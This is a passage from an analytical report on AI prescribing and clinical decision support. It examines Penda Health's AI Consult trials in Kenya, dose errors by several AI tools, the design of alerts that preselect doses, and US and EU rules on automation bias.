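Even if all three systems had counted the same response, the rates would not show which was best. Errors are more common with some drugs, and at hospital B, 8.5% of blood thinner orders needed a change. A system checking those orders will have a higher share of correct alerts than an equally good one checking all drugs. The rate also depends on the threshold for alerting. Suppose one system flags the 10 most suspicious orders, and 6 are wrong. Another flags the same 10 and 40 more, and 16 of the 50 are wrong. The first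 has the better rate (60% against 32%), but it misses 10 errors that the second catches.

To compare two systems fairly, a hospital could run both silently on the same orders and have the same reviewers judge every alert and a sample of the orders that neither system flagged.

Acceptance of MedGuard's alerts fell from 72% to 51% during the year. Alert fatigue could explain the drop, but so could a change in which doctors used the software. The number of users rose from 17 to 44 over the same period, and acceptance varied from 0% in rheumatology to 97% in ophthalmology, so doctors who joined later may have worked in specialties where the suggestions were less useful. Following the original 17 doctors separately would help distinguish these explanations.

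### Green, yellow and red alerts in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, treat most patients. The officers use AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool. The instructions given to AI Consult include Penda's own protocols, a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of which colour to assign to which problems.

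The model runs whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to another. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

- Green appears as a tick and needs no response.
- Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing.

A yellow alert is passive, and a red alert is a soft stop that prescribers can pass without giving a reason. Continuing past a red alert is the default, because prescribers have to go back and edit the prescription to change it.

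One red alert concerned a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. The clinician had prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole, and the model recommended stopping it because the child's stool test showed no parasites. The clinician then removed the drug.

Penda's clinicians had to click a button to consult the first version of the tool, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The team then considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to reverse. When the tool instead checked each field as the clinician left it, the clinician could correct the plan before explaining it.

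Before the team added the green tick, clinicians waited in case an alert was still on its way. In testing, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check, which could produce a second red alert before the clinician had finished typing. The team fixed this fault, which would have led clinicians to dismiss alerts very quickly.

### Fewer errors, after coaching

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics in early 2025. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits with 106 clinicians. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. A panel of 108 doctors used the written notes to rate a sample of visits, without knowing who had used AI.

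In the main seven-week period, clinicians with AI Consult made 12.7% fewer treatment errors, with a plausible range of 6.8% to 18.3%. That is one fewer visit with a treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that reviewers found such errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The rates are high because the category included poor advice to patients and missing follow-up plans as well as wrong drugs, so they are weak evidence about dosing errors.

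Penda also tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. At first the rate was 35% to 40% both among clinicians who could see the alerts and among those who could not. It later fell to 20% among those who could see them and stayed at about 40% among the others.

Clinicians already had the pop-ups when the two rates were similar, so the required click does not explain that fall. Penda had since made the software faster and the alerts more reliable. It had also appointed a colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians and shown them how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers'. In the first month, before most of this work, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison with peers resembles the monthly emails that worked well in the antibiotic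 trial, but Penda made several changes close together, so the study can't separate their effects.

Clinicians may also have learned from the alerts. In the group with the tool, the share of visits with a red alert on the model's first check of any part of the visit fell from 45% to 35%. In the other group, it stayed at 45% to 50%. This is better evidence of learning than HealthPlix's comparison, because it counts problems before clinicians corrected them. But clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that avoided alerts. Their notes became longer, and a fuller note could also make the same treatment look better to a reviewer.

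The alert colours tracked the quality of treatment. Reviewers judged that there were treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment alert was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Since errors were still common even with a green alert, clinicians who read a green tick as approval would be making the same mistake as students who missed prescribing errors because no alert appeared.

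Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. That is very roughly 48 extra minutes for each visit in which the tool prevented a treatment error. Better treatment was not the only benefit, because the tool also prevented errors in diagnosis or history-taking in many visits.

Reviewers agreed only modestly about which visits contained treatment errors (kappa 0.22). Patients treated with the tool's help did not report clearly better results. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of them and 4.3% of the other patients said they weren't feeling better, but only about two in five patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

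### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger test of patients' health in the same network. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analysed 9,347. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or inappropriate prescription. Doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in decided whether each reported event counted as treatment failure.

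Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 1.08, so the difference was not statistically significant.

After adjustment, the estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult. Raw and adjusted results can differ in this way when the groups draw their patients from different clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group.

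Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Few tools could achieve that when most patients recover anyway. The results make a very large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms, although reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the tool.

The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, at many of the same clinics, so some control clinicians may already have learned from AI Consult. This may have made the control group more similar to the AI group than the design suggests. The researchers also added no incentives to follow the alerts, whereas the larger improvement in the earlier study had coincided with Penda's coaching.

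Reviewers rated clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher with AI Consult than without it. The trial's closest test of prescription quality involved feverish patients who needed an antibiotic. Reviewers found a poor or unsafe prescription for 5 of 29 such patients with AI Consult and 14 of 48 without it, but these numbers were too small to show a difference.

### Good advice that clinicians often didn't follow

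The trial's reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts. These covered all parts of care, including tests and diagnoses, so the results don't show how accurate the tool is about doses.

| What reviewers assessed | Result for 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| The AI's advice | 494 definitely safe and appropriate, 424 mostly so, 40 neutral, 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate |
| The clinician's response | 195 followed the advice fully, 573 partly, 232 not at all |
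| Whether that response was justified | 284 justified, 716 not justified |

Reviewers judged 91.8% of the advice safe or mostly safe, but only 28.4% of clinicians' decisions justified. Of the 805 clinicians who followed the advice partly or not at all, at least 521 made a decision that reviewers considered unjustified. That minimum assumes that every clinician who followed the advice fully also made an unjustified decision. In Riyadh, by contrast, reviewers judged most of the sampled dose overrides appropriate.

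If the reviewers were right, clinicians leave too much of AI Consult's good advice unused, and adding friction to its red alerts would be easier to defend than adding it to a typical dose alert. But safe advice can still be unnecessary or impossible to follow. Clinicians in the earlier study asked for advice that took account of which drugs were available locally. One complained that red alerts about injected drugs still appeared after the clinician had noted that the patient was vomiting everything. A reviewer reading the notes may not see every reason a clinician had for not following the advice.

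The trial compared the whole tool with no tool, so it can't show whether requiring clinicians to view red alerts helped. A version that showed the same advice passively might have worked as well.

### Dose errors by AI tools

Neither Kenyan study measured how often the model suggested a wrong dose. Other researchers have tested this directly, usually with difficult cases. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) asked six AI tools for antibiotic doses for three invented patients with failing kidneys, two of them children on a form of dialysis. Six investigators put each case to each tool between July and September 2025, mostly using free versions.

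On average, 63% of the answers agreed with doses the researchers had drawn from published studies, ranging from 28% for Google Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians. The same tool could also give the same person very different answers to an identical question, and in the worst case the highest daily dose was 11 times the lowest.

Showing the calculation didn't guarantee a right answer. For a 10 kg toddler, Claude correctly worked out how fast the dialysis machine would clear fluid, but then recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day, when the researchers' range was 800 to 1,200 mg. It also converted its dose to 13 to 17 mg/kg an hour, ten times the correct conversion. A clinician who saw several correct equations might not check the last line. Claude warned of its own uncertainty in all 18 of its answers, while ChatGPT never did.

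*Don't stop the heart* (2026) tested GPT-5-chat on 20 cases of low potassium, where an overdose can stop the heart. The model's accuracy averaged 45%, or 65% when researchers supplied a dosing guideline. It expressed high confidence in every answer, so its stated confidence would have been useless for deciding which doses to withhold. The right answers were also open to dispute, since outside clinicians agreed with the guideline's recommendations in only about two-thirds of the cases.

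OpenEvidence, the most accurate tool in Hambrick and colleagues' study, still recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medicine, according to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026).

Both sets of test cases were deliberately hard, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The error rates are probably higher than those of today's best tools, and certainly higher than the rates for routine orders such as 5 mg/kg for a healthy child. But the hard cases matter because clinicians are most likely to want help with them.

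### Should an alert preselect the AI's dose?

Suppose a clinician presses Enter without reading the alert. Preselecting an AI's dose instead of "continue" then produces more right doses only if the AI is right more often than the flagged orders are. With the first check in the earlier table of alert accuracy, 99 of the 108 flagged orders are correct, so the AI needs to be right for more than 92% of those patients. With 99.5% specificity, only about 5 of the 14 flagged orders are correct, so the AI needs to be right just over 36% of the time.

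GPT-5-chat's score of 65% with a guideline would pass the second test but fail the first. However, counting right doses treats all wrong doses as equally harmful. An AI that replaces a slightly high dose with a tenfold overdose does far more harm than one that leaves the order alone. A hospital would need to know how bad the AI's worst errors are, and few evaluations are large enough to show this.

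A safer arrangement is to let the AI flag the order and have written rules calculate any dose the software preselects. The rules give the same answer every time, and a pharmacist can check them. If no rule covers the patient, the alert can show the AI's reasoning with neither button selected. Software could also run the same query several times and withhold the dose if the answers differ. This would remove many of the erratic answers that Hambrick and colleagues saw, but not errors the model makes every time.

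None of the studies of AI tools in routine care described here randomised which option a dose alert preselected or how hard the alert was to override. The MedGuard and hybrid studies had no comparison group, and the Kenyan trial varied only whether clinicians had the tool. Hêche and colleagues reviewed models that detect errors and found little evaluation of any kind in routine care. A trial that randomised these alert features could still exist, because their review didn't look for trials of alert design and its search ended in April 2025.

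### What regulators require

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support software does not count as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. An alert that shows the child's weight, the dose per kilogram and the usual range allows this review, while an outlier model's warning that says only "unusual dose" gives the clinician almost nothing to review.

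The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, warned in its 2022 guidance that automation bias is more likely when software gives one specific answer instead of several options, and when the clinician has little time. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its position on single answers, saying it did not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The new policy suits dose alerts better, since often only one dose is right. But the clinician still needs to be able to see why the software recommends that dose.

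The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, Article 14 will require providers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. In Kenya, the medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its oversight.

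Article 14 does not specify which button an alert should highlight, and being able to reverse a preselected dose won't help a clinician who doesn't read the alert.
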